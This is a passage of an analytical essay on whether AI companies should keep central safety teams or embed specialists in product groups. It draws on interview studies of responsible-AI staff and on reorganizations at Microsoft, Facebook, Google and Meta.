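Some dangers only show up across several products. Suppose ten specialists work on ten products that share one underlying model, and the model has a rare fault that each specialist can expect to see about once in two quarters. A sensible specialist treats one odd conversation as a fluke and investigates after a second. If the cases turn up at random, each specialist has a 9% chance of seeing two or more in the same quarter, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 61%. If all ten send their odd conversations to one team, that team can expect five in the quarter and has a 96% chance of seeing at least two.

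Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, had advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) argues that when information is fragmented across an organization, decision-makers cannot recognize that evidence of a drift towards danger is building up. A company could get much of the benefit of pooling information from a shared log and a weekly call, without a separate team. But somebody has to keep the log and remind busy people to fill it in, and no single product manager has much reason to fund that work.

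Methods are hard to maintain for similar reasons. Ruth spent a week designing her test of very long conversations. A specialist on a tutoring product will probably design a slightly different one, so nobody can compare the two products. When Ruth leaves, her test may well stop running. Her product manager, who may not be able to tell a good tester from a bad one, will choose her successor.

Long research projects probably suffer most without a central team. Suppose a study of why safeguards weaken in long conversations would take one person 20 weeks and then save two weeks of work in each of forty product groups. The company would save 80 weeks of work, but a product manager who assigned someone to the study would use 20 weeks to save their own group two. None of the forty managers will start it, and each has a reasonable basis for that decision. A central team with its own budget would at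 least compare the 20 weeks with the savings across the whole company.

A manager with a release this quarter will tend to rank such work last anyway. Woods treats this as the normal effect of pressure to produce, since people working hard to meet immediate goals give up tasks that serve long-term ones such as safety. The erosion is hard to see while it is happening, and he calls it a paradox that investment in safety matters most when an organization has the least to spare. He also describes how skilled weather forecasters look for the unsettled part of the day's weather and keep time free to pursue small discrepancies, most of which turn out not to matter, while less skilled ones react to problems as they come up. Even a skilled safety specialist will find it hard to work as the skilled forecasters do if a product group sets her schedule.

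### Who was responsible

After an accident, regulators, courts and journalists will want to know who should have prevented it. A central team has a head they can ask. If the company has dispersed its specialists, responsibility may be split among a dozen people in a dozen groups, each responsible for part of one product.

The public record is not much clearer at companies that have kept their teams. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' documents on managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve had established a central risk function to coordinate all of its risk management. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Microsoft explicitly designated owners for particular risks. Ten of the twelve scored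 at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to release a model, but the reviewers still found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down, and actual practice may be better or worse. Clear responsibility may not require a large team. Anthropic scored far above the others on the executive role because it names one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant decisions to train and deploy models. A company could appoint someone like that and embed the rest of its safety staff in product teams, but the officer would then have to learn about problems from people who work for the product groups.

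Regulators have also started to care about who is responsible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they handle systemic risk, and to report the results of those assessments to the board or its equivalent. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out how internal auditors could do this job. If a company said that systemic risk has no single owner, as OpenAI has said of ethics, that would be a poor answer under the code.

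### How a separate team can fail

Defenders of embedding can reply that many separate teams achieve very little. Woods calls their dilemma "cold water and an empty gun". A safety group raises questions that stop progress (the cold water), but has little to offer when the people doing the work ask how to fix the problem within their budget and schedule (the empty gun). Managers therefore sideline the group, and if they feel threatened, they may keep it away from real decisions and busy compiling irrelevant counts. After an accident, everyone listens to the group until the memory fades.

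He wants a safety group to have its own funding and leaders who are chosen and accountable outside the normal chain of command. He also wants it to control substantial resources, so that it can help fix what it finds, and to take part in everyday decisions such as readiness reviews. He admits that these requirements conflict, because the group depends more on the people it is supposed to question as it gets closer to daily work.

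Senior managers can also deny a separate team the resources it needs. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his safety team had struggled to get computing power. Managers can also compromise the team's independence. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists this kind of capture among the main limits of internal audit, along with the friction it adds. Gomez and colleagues find that audits that test the model itself, which are closest to the danger, cause the most friction and go out of date fastest. Audits of who makes which decisions need fewer resources and stay current longer, but they will not find a flaw in a chatbot's memory.

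A separate check can also exist for show. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who observed children's wards described the second nurse's signature as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A central reviewer who has approved thirty updates to the same chatbot might well see no point in fully reviewing the next one.

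These failures are a good reason not to treat the existence of a safety team as evidence of safety, but a weaker reason to disband one. A product manager can ignore an embedded specialist as easily as a vice president can ignore a central team, and can do it without anyone else finding out. An embedded specialist can also sign off as a formality, and she has no budget of her own. Most of the failures come from a lack of money, information or power, and moving staff into product teams fixes only the lack of information.

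A more serious reply is based on the multitask model itself. If launch work pays too much relative to safety work, the company can pay more for safety work inside the product groups. With a launch reward of 0.8, raising the safety reward from 0.4 to 0.7 brings safety effort back up from zero to 0.4, while launch effort falls only from 0.8 to 0.6. The company doesn't need a second person, and the specialist stays in the meetings where engineers make the early choices.

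This works if the company can measure safety effort, and the obvious measures are bad. If it counts problems found, people will report trivial ones. If it counts incidents, people will be slow to report them, and if it counts completed reviews, it will get Krieger's box-checking. A standard set of risky prompts is better, but a product group that knows the prompts can train its model to pass them, roughly as the geography teacher did with her pupils. The results are more trustworthy if someone outside the group chooses the prompts, keeps them secret and runs them without warning, much as the technical agency did when it went back to the plants in Gujarat. That agency repeated only a fifth of the readings, so this doesn't need many people. Even a few would be an independent check, and they could not report to the product manager.

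## What interviews with responsible-AI staff show about access and authority

Most of the evidence so far has come from economic models, factories and hospital wards, but between late 2019 and mid-2023, three groups of researchers interviewed responsible-AI staff about their work. The interviewees talked at length about when they heard of a product's problems and what happened after they reported them, though none of the groups set out to compare central teams with embedded specialists.

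### Who took part

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on 26 interviews from late 2019 with people at 19 organizations. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers, product managers and policy staff, and 21 of them worked in the United States. Only 15 had an official responsible-AI role, while the other 11 volunteered their time. More than half worked alone on the subject, so many of them had no central team that could be disbanded.

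*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning and had no ethics duties, and were included to give the view of people ethics staff deal with. The researchers had to contact more than 150 people to get these interviews, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

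*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives the fullest account of relations with product groups. It is based on interviews with 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to businesses. All had worked on the ethics of actual products within the previous three years. Several lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews.

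These samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through referrals. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, although nondisclosure agreements probably kept some of the worst stories from being told. Rakova and her co-authors worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, so they were partly interviewing their peers. That probably made participants more candid, and it may have made the researchers more sympathetic.

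Nearly all the interviewees also describe the argument from the same side. The interviews can show where staff thought their work got stuck, but not how many harms either arrangement prevented, because no one examined the companies' products or compared them before and after a reorganization.

### Finding out about products

A former member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had its own product managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product". Every group in the company used AI, and the team was supposed to find groups to work with. Others described a similar search. An early recruit to a new team spent much of the time getting to know product groups, and relied on "folk knowledge" to work out which systems the team should audit. Staff also gave workshops and talks, partly to make themselves known. These efforts led to useful collaborations but took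 time away from looking for harm.

The product groups that let ethics staff in were often ones whose people already cared about fairness and had time to spare. Ali and colleagues heard that ethics staff sometimes gave up on groups that were indifferent or annoyed. A central team that works this way mostly sees the products of careful groups, which are probably not the most dangerous products. Suppose it gets into 12 of 40 groups and finds every problem there. If all the groups have the same number of problems, it finds 30% of the company's total. If each welcoming group has half as many problems as each of the others, it finds about 18%.

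Ali and colleagues report that even product groups willing to consult ethics staff often did so after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when serious suggestions had to be rushed in or came too late to use. Staff consulted at the design stage had better experiences. One of them, a philosopher by background, thought early contact would remove most of the anger on both sides, and wondered why a team "ended up going to ethics review so late in the game".

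Being consulted late also changed what responsible-AI staff asked for. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that product groups nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end. The engineer had therefore stopped putting much effort into recommending thorough solutions, such as collecting new data, and concentrated on repairs that a group could still make. Someone who looked only at the requests would wrongly conclude that this company's ethics staff wanted small changes and usually got them.

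Other interviewees lacked basic information. A product manager said groups sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to agree on repairs in advance. An applied scientist could not access a version of the product that behaved like the one customers would use, and had to write programs to collect the product's answers from the outside.

Where the ethics teams in the 2023 interviews sat within their companies also supports embedding. They belonged to product or engineering divisions, such as groups that build machine-learning infrastructure or internal tools, and were central only in that they served many products and owned none. Even this limited closeness helped, because staff who heard more about product groups' plans could choose goals to match. A specialist inside a single product group would presumably hear even more.

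When Rakova and her colleagues asked interviewees to imagine an ideal future, the interviewees hoped their companies would build responsibility into all the work of product teams. One suggested that, while engineers developed a product, someone should write documents assessing its risks and how to reduce them. In a few organizations, responsible-AI staff already sat in product groups. But most interviewees also imagined required reviews before any new feature came out, so they don't seem to have considered embedding a replacement for them.

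One of the four outsiders in Ali's study, a director at a large technology company whom the researchers call Siva, made the workload argument most strongly. He bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said. He is surely right. He added that each team had its own standards, that the company reviewed its launches, and that he had never noticed a fairness problem close to a launch or after one, because the company was well managed.

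Academics had in fact criticized Siva's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. His case suggests that groups without specialists judge themselves poorly. He may be fairly typical. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are weak evidence, but they are consistent with central teams depending on personal contacts.

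### Who decided what to fix

The same interviews are much less encouraging about authority. In Ali's study, product managers controlled the time and money needed for ethics work, such as paying for a new dataset, relabelling an old one, or finding staff to run a fairness test. If the company had set nothing aside for this, the ethics staff asked the product manager to take it out of the project's budget. Product managers were rarely hostile and often agreed with the aim, but they had a launch date to meet. A former engineer said that no vice president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

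The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem disrupts a product group very little, whereas fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. At one company, the ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system engineers use to compare two versions of a product on real users. Every engineer running a comparison could then see the figure, but a member of the team said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

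The applied scientist who had to collect a product's answers from outside also described being brought in by a company to reduce the risks of a major launch, with three months for the work. The instructions were to do one's best, but "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". On a generative AI product, the same scientist's team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product group refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted the team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

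That scientist's team had been experimenting with temporary embedding. For its last few projects it had worked closely with product groups, but it joined at different stages, saw different amounts of the work, and got very different levels of staff and priority. It is not clear whether the three-month assignment was one of these projects, but the team's experience suggests that working alongside a product group doesn't guarantee that a specialist arrives early or that anyone listens.

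Rakova and colleagues report that staff permanently embedded in product teams also often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), which may have nothing to do with harm. The multitask model predicts this pressure. Ethics staff outside product groups faced it too. An intern in Ali's study, at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, had to show that slowing down parts of the platform would cost less than leaving them alone. He did not think he had seen strong enough evidence to show this during his time there.

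Many ethics staff did not ask for a veto. The scientist who was told that the findings would not matter thought it right that product managers decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Eight others in that study similarly saw their role as giving product groups accurate information. Some may have been making the best of a weak position. Rakova and her colleagues heard a different view at a conference workshop, where they asked 13 small groups to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, and they wanted no other consideration to override that veto. The participants had chosen to come because they cared about the subject, and since the company was imaginary, they did not have to work with its product managers afterwards.

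Without formal authority, staff relied on being liked. They learned each group's jargon, avoided the word "ethics", and tried not to send engineers too many messages. Frequent reorganizations undid much of this work. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Embedding specialists in a product group gives each of them one strong relationship in place of many weak ones, which is better until the company reorganizes the group. Breaking up a central team is also a reorganization, so specialists may lose many of their contacts elsewhere as soon as they move.

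People who objected also bore the risk themselves. One interviewee, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", without any protection, if a problem surfaced around a launch. Ali and colleagues argue that this risk falls most heavily on staff from marginalized backgrounds, who often feel the strongest duty to speak. A lone specialist in a product group probably faces more risk than a member of a team, which can raise an objection without attaching one person's name to it.

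### Policies that change little

Ali and colleagues explain these findings through decoupling, an idea the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. An organization under outside pressure adopts a formal policy, but its daily work goes on much as before. A school principal, for instance, may announce a new way of teaching but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers use it. A second kind is harder to spot because people do follow the policy, but it has little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second kind because its results are hard to measure.

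One company may have a central team that measures fairness carefully while product groups ignore its figures. Another may announce that safety is now part of everyone's work but leave every engineer's goals unchanged. Outsiders see a policy at both companies. The problem may be harder to detect at the second, because members of a neglected central team know they are being ignored and may eventually tell a researcher.

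Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes the gap. Ali and colleagues build on a 2019 study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd of "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics inside technology companies. Metcalf, Moss and boyd blamed common industry beliefs that technology can solve most problems, that talent deserves to be in charge, and that the market should settle what gets built. If they are right, moving specialists within the company will change little, because the specialists will meet the same beliefs everywhere. Ali and colleagues add more ordinary obstacles, such as launch dates, performance measures and reorganizations. A company can change those, and it matters who sets them.

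### When staff did get their way

In the 2023 interviews, staff had more influence at companies that required a review before release. These reviews usually began as optional, and one person remembered "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product groups to take part. Later, with support from senior leaders, the companies made them compulsory. Product groups then had to document risks and test results and pass several checkpoints, with named people approving each stage. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before release and schedule the rest for later versions. Some interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a group had picked only its flattering data.

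This finding doesn't clearly support either arrangement. A required review improves access because the product group has to go to the reviewers. It also seems to make groups think about harm in advance, which is some evidence against the worry that a separate check makes engineers careless. And it adds some authority, because somebody has to approve the release. None of this depends much on whether the specialists are embedded, because a company could require a review, or not, under either arrangement.

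Only a few of the people in Ali's study worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of a project and had a committee review any product the assessment marked as sensitive. Most of them liked this system. Others worried about checklists but granted that even a checklist might bring an expert into the conversation.

But the scientist whose findings would not matter worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The company may have followed its review process for ordinary products, while senior leaders had already promised a date for this one. In that case the rule was weakest for a launch the company considered a high priority, and such launches may also reach the most people. Or the review may have worked as designed, but few problems counted as essential to fix. One person's memory of one launch isn't enough to show which explanation is right.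 Either way, executives can waive a rule that depends on their support, and interviewees knew this, with one saying that leaders could wipe out a team's work "overnight".

Pressure from outside the company gave staff firmer support. In the 2023 interviews, the most effective argument for a change was that the law required it. One participant said that a single lawyer who says so "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". During elections and for a while after a scandal, product groups let ethics staff change models with much less argument, and some emergency repairs became lasting projects.

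Relying on the law and on crises narrows the work to whatever regulators and journalists already care about. One product manager said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near future, and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Staff also struggled to get support for fixing problems that affect few users. When one engineer wanted to promote better local news and community posts, the product group objected that these made up too small a share of the content to change its main measure. Ruth's flaw would probably have met the same objection unless a law on children's safety covered it. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest version of a product that works.

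### Studies since 2024

All three sets of interviews took place before Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, and two of them before most companies sold generative AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that companies have added formal roles and procedures, particularly since 2023. Fairness testing has become routine for some developers, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Defenders of embedding want such rewards, though the reviewers also report a danger that the work will turn into form-filling.

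The low priority of the work has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put responsible AI behind other development. Model developers or product groups still often set the staff's timetables and budgets, which may leave time for only a shallow test. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 161 studies include the one by Rakova and colleagues and many others built the same way. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. So the finding rests mostly on what staff say, though many of them have said similar things over six years and in many companies.

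Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 people in product management and surveyed 303 more in product roles. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead, but these managers mostly saw themselves as what the researchers call guardrails, people who keep to standards set by those above them. Some, usually at large companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

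That remark supports Chloé Bakalar's complaint that a separate team gives everyone else an excuse, but it also creates a problem for embedding. Ruth's product manager at least made a decision about her flaw, while a manager like those in this study might not think the decision was his. He might assume that the lawyers had cleared the chatbot, or pass the question to a vice president who has never heard of Ruth. Smith and colleagues list delaying a product among the actions that need wider support from the organization, rather than those a manager can take alone. They also heard that promotions depended heavily on shipping, which would give a manager reason to hesitate before delaying a launch.

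In the survey, respondents whose leaders were committed to responsible AI, or whose company had a policy on it, were more likely to report each of the eight practices the researchers listed, which suggests that both help. The largest association was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The odds of such testing were about 14 times as high with a policy. However, odds exaggerate differences in how common something is. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, about 43% of those with one would, which is between eight and nine times the share.

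The survey also does not show that the policies caused the testing, since a company worried about its products might well introduce both. Only about half of the 303 respondents were product managers, and many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, where they may have used AI tools without building any. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped recruit interviewees.

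Studies disagree somewhat about how much compulsion matters. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) draws on an assessment of several semi-independent business units, where central teams often offered toolkits and training without requiring anyone to use them. Local teams interpreted the same principles differently. People were more likely to use tools that were already part of their software, and the paper concludes that this integration matters more than policy mandates. The 2023 interviews suggest that this is true of tools but less true of decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could spread technical tools without much help from senior leaders, but needed those leaders to impose a new release procedure. Engineers also ignored the fairness measure they saw, even though it was well integrated.

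None of the four interview studies set out to recruit safety staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. Those staff may test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under rules their employers have published. They may have more power than a fairness team, or they may just have more paperwork to complete.

Ahlawat and colleagues propose a measurement from which outsiders would learn more than from another round of interviews. A company that has built a test into its release system could record how often an update fails the test and is released anyway. Suppose 40 updates fail in the year before a reorganization, and the product group releases 30 of them unchanged. In the year after, with specialists embedded, 60 fail and the group releases 36 unchanged. The share released anyway has fallen from 75% to 60%, and the number fixed or dropped has risen from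 10 to 24. That would be fairly good evidence for embedding, although updates may also fail more often because the product has got worse. Someone outside the product group would have to set the pass mark, or the group could improve its figures by lowering it.

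## Whether the people and the work survive the move

Few companies, if any, publish a count like that, so outsiders who want to know how a move into product teams went have to find out what happened to the people. A company that breaks up a team will usually say where the members are going, but it rarely reports a year later how many are still there, what they work on, or which of the old team's tasks have stopped. Journalists and former staff have filled some of these gaps for Microsoft, Facebook and Google, and for OpenAI, which has dissolved safety teams since 2024.

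### How a team shrinks without a layoff

Suppose a company moves all 24 members of its central safety team into product groups without laying anyone off. Over the next two years, six leave through normal turnover and the company does not replace them. The other 18 stay, but their new managers fill half their week with product work. The company's safety work has fallen from 24 full-time equivalents to 9.

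The half-weeks account for nine of the fifteen lost full-time equivalents, and the departures for the other six. Neither would look like a cut to anyone inside the company. Six departures out of 24 in two years is an unremarkable rate of about 13% a year. But while the head of safety would probably fill a vacancy in a central team with another safety specialist, a product manager filling one in a product group may need a database engineer more. If people kept leaving at the same rate for two more years and weren't replaced, the company would be down to about seven full-time equivalents.

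Meanwhile the company could truthfully tell a journalist that it had laid off no safety staff, that three quarters of the old team still worked there, and that product groups had their own safety specialists for the first time.

Defenders of embedding could fairly answer that an hour inside a product group is worth more than an hour in a central team. Ethics staff in the 2023 interviews spent a good part of their time looking for product groups that would work with them. If the 24 people in the central team had been losing 40% of their week this way, they were doing only 14.4 full-time equivalents of safety work. That is still more than the nine embedded equivalents, and the central team would have had to lose 62.5% of its week for the two to be equal. Embedding can also help specialists hear of problems sooner. Those who hear of a problem in November can get it fixed in two days, so nine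 embedded equivalents could in principle prevent more harm than 24 central ones. To judge a real case, an outsider would need to know at least how many people stayed and how much of their week went on safety.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The best-documented case is at Microsoft, which shrank a responsible AI team, told its remaining members that the work was moving into product teams, and then abolished the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* first reported this in March 2023, drawing on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting.

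The ethics and society team was part of Microsoft's AI organization and had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team helped product builders work out how to apply them. A former employee said that people would read the principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team also invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone.

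Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022, according to Platformer. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the team that the pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the organization. When one employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm that the company had already done to society, he said he didn't think he would. The team ended about five months after the cut, on 6 March 2023.

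Montgomery argued for embedding only when staff asked what would become of the team. He said it was not going away but "evolving toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams", and that the central hub was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities".

Both reasons may have been sincere, but the first undermines the second. A product team racing to release a model has little time for a specialist who wants to spend a week looking for a flaw. If the multitask model is roughly right, specialists who join the team then will drift towards helping with the launch.

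For the next five months Microsoft had something that loosely resembled hub and spoke. Most members of the old team had transferred elsewhere in the company, but Platformer did not report how many went to product teams or what they did there. Subtracting the seven who remained from 30 does not reliably give the number, because 30 was the team's size in 2020 and it may have been smaller by the time of the cut. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

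Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, paraphrased this as product teams now being "stocked up with" such people, a firmer claim than the company made. Microsoft gave no number, and it is hard to know whom to count if everyone at the company is accountable. The number could also have risen over the six years but fallen in the last six months, for example from 20 in 2017 to 200 in 2022 and then to 150 in 2023.

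Microsoft's reply had some substance, though. Platformer counted three groups still working on responsible AI after the cut: the Office of Responsible AI, a group that advised senior leaders, and one that helped people use responsible-AI tools in Microsoft's cloud services. So Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules and lost a team that worked with designers to apply them. If the aim was to bring safety closer to products, that was an odd choice, unless specialists in the product teams had already taken over that work. Microsoft implied that they had, but the employees Platformer interviewed thought nobody had.

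One of the team's last projects shows how much there was to lose. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written requests. Requests that named an artist and a medium, such as photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, the team warned of harm to the artists and, perhaps to persuade its readers, of damage to Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking requests that named living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name.

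Employees say Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a few test countries that October, the same month it cut the team. Microsoft says that it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have addressed the concerns without adopting the remedies the team wanted. Either way, the team saw the problem in time but could not make Microsoft adopt its solution. Some of the people most likely to notice the next such problem were gone after Microsoft abolished the team, and losing access to them probably mattered more than losing the team's limited authority.

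### Facebook and Google: from one central team to another

In two other well-known cases, often described as companies scattering their safety staff, most of the specialists moved from one central team to another. In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, a unit of roughly 300 people that had been at the centre of disputed decisions about politicians' posts and about Facebook's influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. Its members joined a larger organization called Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen, as The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported from internal memos.

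Frances Haugen, a product manager in Civic Integrity who later leaked thousands of internal documents, told a Senate hearing that Facebook had "dissolved" the unit and that this "felt like a betrayal" of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe, according to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021). Facebook denied to VICE News, for *Facebook Whistleblower Says Company Chooses 'Profits Over Safety' All The Time*, that it had disbanded anything. It said it had integrated the work into "a more cohesive, larger organization" to expand it. "We didn't dissolve that team," Monika Bickert, the vice president of content policy, said in a television interview that Media Matters transcribed. She said Facebook had built a bigger team and the old one had become part of it.

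They were describing the same move. The members still worked for a central group in the company, not for product managers, and on paper the company had a reasonable case. But the members lost a unit devoted to elections and politics, with its own head. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran it, was on leave at the time, and The Information expected him to look for a new role when he came back.

Haugen's testimony includes one of the few accounts of what happened to the staff afterwards. She joined a group of seven working on inauthentic behaviour, which broadly means networks of fake accounts. About three quarters of the group had come from Civic Integrity. Roughly six months after the reorganization, she said, "all of us" left the group within the same six weeks, some moving to other parts of Facebook and others leaving the company. She said they had lost faith that the changes they hoped for were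 coming. That is a high rate of loss, but the group was only seven people out of 300, and she was one of them. Those who moved within the company may have continued similar work.

*As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, Editor & Publisher's 2022 summary of a New York Times report, gives figures for a wider team. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met regularly with an election team that included more than 300 people from across the company. By 2022 the company had dispersed the core of that team. About 60 people focused mainly on elections, and the others split their time between elections and other projects. The cross-company team was about the same size as Civic Integrity and must have overlapped with it, but the two were not identical.

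Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a digest by a campaign group, presented these figures as an 80% cut in core election staff (and misdated the article by a year). The true loss could be much smaller because, as in the example of the 24 specialists, people outside the core team may still have done some of the work. The New York Times's headcount is useful, but measuring the loss also requires knowing how much time people spent on elections. If 240 others still gave a quarter of their time, that would add 60 full-time equivalents, for a total of 120. The company would then have lost 60% of the work if everyone had worked full-time on elections in 2020, but only 20% if they had worked on them half-time, which is plausible for people drawn from across a company. Some decline was also natural, because midterm elections draw less attention than presidential ones.

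Facebook preferred to cite its total safety and security staff. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, put this at more than 40,000 people, up from 35,000. Civic Integrity's 300 people would be less than 1% of that total, so Facebook could have lost all of them and still reported growth.

Rosen's post is more useful on which tasks continued. He wrote that Facebook kept its election operations centre open until after the inauguration in January 2021. From late 2019 it also phased out ranking models that promoted political posts based on how likely users were to share them, and those changes were still in place in October 2021. It gradually switched off some emergency measures as warning signs faded, and kept many others. Critics have blamed the break-up for a weak response to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Rosen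 called it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one set of measures. Neither side has produced evidence that settles how much the reorganization mattered.

Rosen did not mention the unit's weekly meeting, which Haugen described in the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). Every Thursday, Civic Integrity held a launch review of about two hours that also covered partly finished projects, so its specialists had a regular chance to hear about problems before release. A reorganization can end a meeting like that even if every participant keeps a job, because the meeting belongs to the unit.

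The meeting did not always lead to action. In August 2020 it considered a finding that when Facebook removed a group for violence, the organisers could start a new one with the same name and administrators, and Facebook would treat it as having no record. According to Haugen, who was there, Facebook ruled out aggressive action because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She was not sure what the company did later, though a reporter had told her that it did something. So even before the merger, when the unit had 300 people and its own weekly review, growth could outweigh a safety finding.

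Google's Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded in 2018, checked internal projects against the company's published AI principles. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* described a team of experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice that worked with product and engineering teams. Gennai left suddenly, and in early 2024 Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety, in its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees took this as a sign that the company's commitment was weakening.

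The team's destination alone suggests they may have been too pessimistic. Global affairs does not ship products, so the reviewers did not end up reporting to a product manager. Most of them also moved together, so they could keep their methods and cover for one another, which scattered specialists cannot do. But the 90% figure leaves out that the person who left was the founder. At Facebook, too, the head of the unit was about to look for another job. This matters because the head of a team is usually the person who can call a vice president and who argues for a replacement when somebody leaves.

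### Meta's teams after 2022

Less is publicly known about what happened to the two teams that Meta broke up. When the company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a spokesman said most members would continue similar work elsewhere, but Meta did not guarantee them jobs, according to APH Networks. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reported that the company was "committed to the team's goals" but gave no reason for the change. Meta did not say who would pursue those goals if the team's members did not.

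Members of the Responsible AI team had new positions to go to in November 2023, but Meta has since reorganized its AI staff more than once. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that in May 2025 the company divided its AI organization into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took charge of the Llama models. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told staff in a memo that the new structure would give each group "more ownership" while minimizing dependencies between teams and making the remaining ones explicit. He was probably thinking of engineering, but a safety review by another group is also a dependency, and a manager who took the memo seriously would have a reason to avoid one.

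Meta cut no jobs in that reorganization, but in October 2025 it cut 600 roles from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025). In May 2026 it laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and planned to change the roles of another 7,000 (NPR, *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026). A specialist who stayed in Meta's AI division after November 2023 would have gone through a reorganization and two rounds of layoffs within thirty months. Nobody seems to have reported how many of the roughly 25 still do safety work.

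Layoffs can hit a central team just as hard, as they did at Meta earlier in 2023, but an outsider can see a central team shrink. Business Insider could report that Meta's Responsible AI team had fallen from nearly 40 people to about 25 because its members were still grouped together. After the staff moved to product teams, a journalist would have had to find each person separately to count them.

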